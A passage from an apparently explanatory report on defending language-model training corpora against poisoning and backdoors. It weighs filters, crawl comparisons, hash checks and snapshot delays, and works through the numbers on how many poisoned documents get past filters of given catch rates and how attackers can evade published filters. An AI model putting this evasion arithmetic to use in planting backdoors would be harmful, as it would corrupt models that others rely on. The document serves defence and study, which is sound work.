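Operators' careless mistakes can also expose them. Icard and colleagues used a language model to search the French propaganda articles for leftover instructions. One article had been published with a ten-point checklist, generated along with the text, confirming that the article condemned Emmanuel Macron and favoured Vladimir Putin. Such mistakes appeared in 238 articles (9%), but these came from 50 of the 84 websites, so a developer who blocked every website with at least one mistake would block about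 60% of the network. Liu and colleagues used similar reasoning to find paid searchers.

Icard and colleagues also found that quoted sentences made up about 11% of the average propaganda article, compared with 32% in the mainstream press, and that the propaganda was vaguer and more negative. These differences might help rank websites for a person to inspect, but they would be a poor reason to delete an individual article, because many honest opinion columns are negative and quote nobody.

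Graf and colleagues also propose using a document's origin to flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or to give those pages less weight. Going by their scans, this would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages, but they did not test it. An attacker could avoid the measure by creating accounts, but that would make each comment more expensive.

### Comparing copies over time

Search engines watch for sudden rises in searches for a phrase. Graf and colleagues propose a counterpart for training data, in which developers compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag any page that has gained comments. Common Crawl keeps its old releases, so developers already have copies to compare. However, nobody has shown that this would separate planted comments from real ones. Busy pages gain comments every day, and a page crawled only once has no earlier copy for comparison.

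A surge across many pages might be more revealing. If Quillmere's name appeared in new comments on 300 unrelated websites in the same month, a developer would have good reason to look at them. The surge wouldn't prove that anyone had organised the comments, since a news story can cause one too, as it does with searches.

Developers do have more time than search engines. Bing had to decide within minutes whether to suggest a newly popular query, but a developer can leave the newest text out of a corpus and check later whether the website's owner has deleted it. The delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots also uses this extra time. During the delay, the snapshot would take in only trusted editors' corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete good text.

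They also put a figure on their other proposal, which was to copy the articles in random order. They estimated that editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying were spread over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a malicious edit would be

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%.$$

That leaves about 10% unprotected, which is more than the 6.5% estimated for well-timed edits under the existing system. But the two figures can't be compared, because the lower one includes only edits that were certain to be in place at the right time, while the higher one relies on an average that a few slow corrections can inflate. It is therefore unclear how much random order would help. It would help less if an attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts or chose articles that few editors watch.

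Carlini and colleagues don't think either method would work for Common Crawl, because nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole and there is no trusted version of a page to go back to. An honest website may replace everything on a page overnight.

Six picture datasets now include file hashes, so this defence is much further along in practice than these ideas, but hashes work only if people check them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, and of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when someone resizes a picture, would reject fewer harmless files, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it because an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match.

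### Defences with no counterpart

A search engine can ignore the 101st search from the same computer, but an AI developer receives a crawled page after people have posted on it, too late to limit how often they post. Website owners could limit posting instead by requiring accounts, restricting how often people post or flagging repeated comments, as Graf and colleagues recommend. A change to WordPress alone would help considerably, since it was present on 79% of the pages with an open comment form. However, website owners would do the work and AI companies would get much of the benefit, although owners have their own reasons to dislike spam.

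Complaints don't carry over well either, because deleting a web page does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. A complaint can still help with the next corpus if the developer traces a false answer to particular pages and excludes them. Backdoors will rarely lead to complaints, because ordinary users don't type the trigger.

### How good a filter has to be

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents installed the gibberish backdoor and 100 did not. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents. Of 250, about 12 would remain, far below the number that failed. If a filter catches a share $c$ and the attacker needs $k$ documents to get through, the attacker has to plant

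$$\frac{k}{1-c}.$$

| Share caught | Left from 250 | Needed to leave 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 80% | 50 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 95% | about 12 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 to get 250 into the corpus. An extra filter that caught 95% of the comments that had passed every other check would raise that to about 126,000.

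The filter will also discard clean documents by mistake. The largest corpus in the experiments had 260 billion tokens, or some 150 million documents if they were about as long as the poisoned ones. If the filter wrongly discards 0.1% of them, it removes 150,000 clean documents and about 238 poisoned ones. Only one discarded document in about 630 is poisoned:

$$\frac{238}{238 + 150{,}000} \approx 0.16\%$$

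This would be useless for identifying attackers, but it can protect a model with little loss of useful data, because the developer keeps 99.9% of the clean text and most of what is lost has close equivalents elsewhere in the corpus. Olmo 3's data filtering removed a much larger share of documents to improve quality.

A developer curating training data can accept a false-alarm rate of 1% or even 10% if that makes the filter catch more poison. A search engine needs a much lower rate. Even at 0.1%, it would have wrongly removed about 67,000 of the 67 million Google suggestions that Wang and colleagues collected. Each of those belongs to a particular query, and some are the names of honest businesses whose customers would notice.

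Even discarding documents at random gives some crude protection against a backdoor of this kind, which depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. A developer who discarded a random 95% of a crawl would also keep only about 12 of 250 poisoned documents. Random discarding would not help against a false claim that competes with true ones, because it would reduce both in the same proportion. A filter that recognises the planted text works against either attack. In an earlier example, 1,000 planted sentences praising Quillmere made up 83% of all recommendations for plumbers in Eastmarch. If a filter removed 95% of them and kept the 200 rival recommendations, Quillmere's share would fall to 20%.

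More ambitious backdoors leave the developer more room for error. A filter that caught 90% of the 500,000 documents Hu and colleagues planted for their largest model would have left 50,000. With 50,000 documents, the rare trigger worked 0.8% of the time instead of 10.5%, although the lower figure comes from a single training run.

### When the catch rate falls

A catch rate of 95% is an assumption that the tests on fluent text don't support. A filter like the public code pipeline would leave about 234 of 250 poisoned files in the data.

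An average catch rate can also hide the worst case. The arithmetic assumes that each document is a separate chance to catch the attacker, but one person's documents usually share a style. A filter that catches every document from 19 campaigns out of 20 and none from the twentieth still has a catch rate of 95%, but the twentieth attacker gets all 250 documents through. Developers should therefore check how a filter performs on each kind of poison, not only on average.

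Attackers can lower the catch rate by choosing text that resembles what the filter accepts. If the rate fell from 95% to 50%, an attacker would have to plant only 500 documents instead of 5,000. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their filters are more exposed, because attackers can test text on them in advance. In the few experiments with this, it helped tarpit pages but not planted comments.

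However, the order of events favours the developer. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the corpus and the trained model. Someone who manipulates autocomplete can respond to a new filter the same day, but a poisoner can't revise a page that Common Crawl has already stored. A filter invented next year can therefore still remove text planted today, as long as the developer applies it before training the next model.

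### What heavy filtering costs

Filtering errors affect some subjects more than others. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 0.3% of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects, but 13.0% of Poison Fountain's imitation of such documentation. A developer who made the pipeline's rules stricter would lose real manuals faster than fake ones. On a subject with only a few hundred pages, that loss could also leave less true text to outweigh a planted claim.

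Wrongly filtering out good text does more harm in languages that have little of it. Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English but only about 10 million of Latgalian, which is spoken in eastern Latvia. If a filter wrongly removed a tenth of each, they would still have more English than they could need, but the lost Latgalian might not exist anywhere else on the web. They acknowledge that their strict treatment of Russian may have left the model without some of the social and cultural detail found in places such as forums.

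These languages are also easier to attack. Graf and colleagues note that it takes less planted text to saturate the web in a language with few pages, and smaller editions of Wikipedia have fewer people to undo bad edits. Developers add to the problem by repeating scarce text. TildeOpen was trained on each Latvian document 2.35 times on average, so 107 poisoned Latvian documents would have appeared about 250 times. Nobody has tested whether repeated copies install a backdoor as well as different documents do, but a developer who repeats a small language's text has a reason to check it more carefully than the rest.
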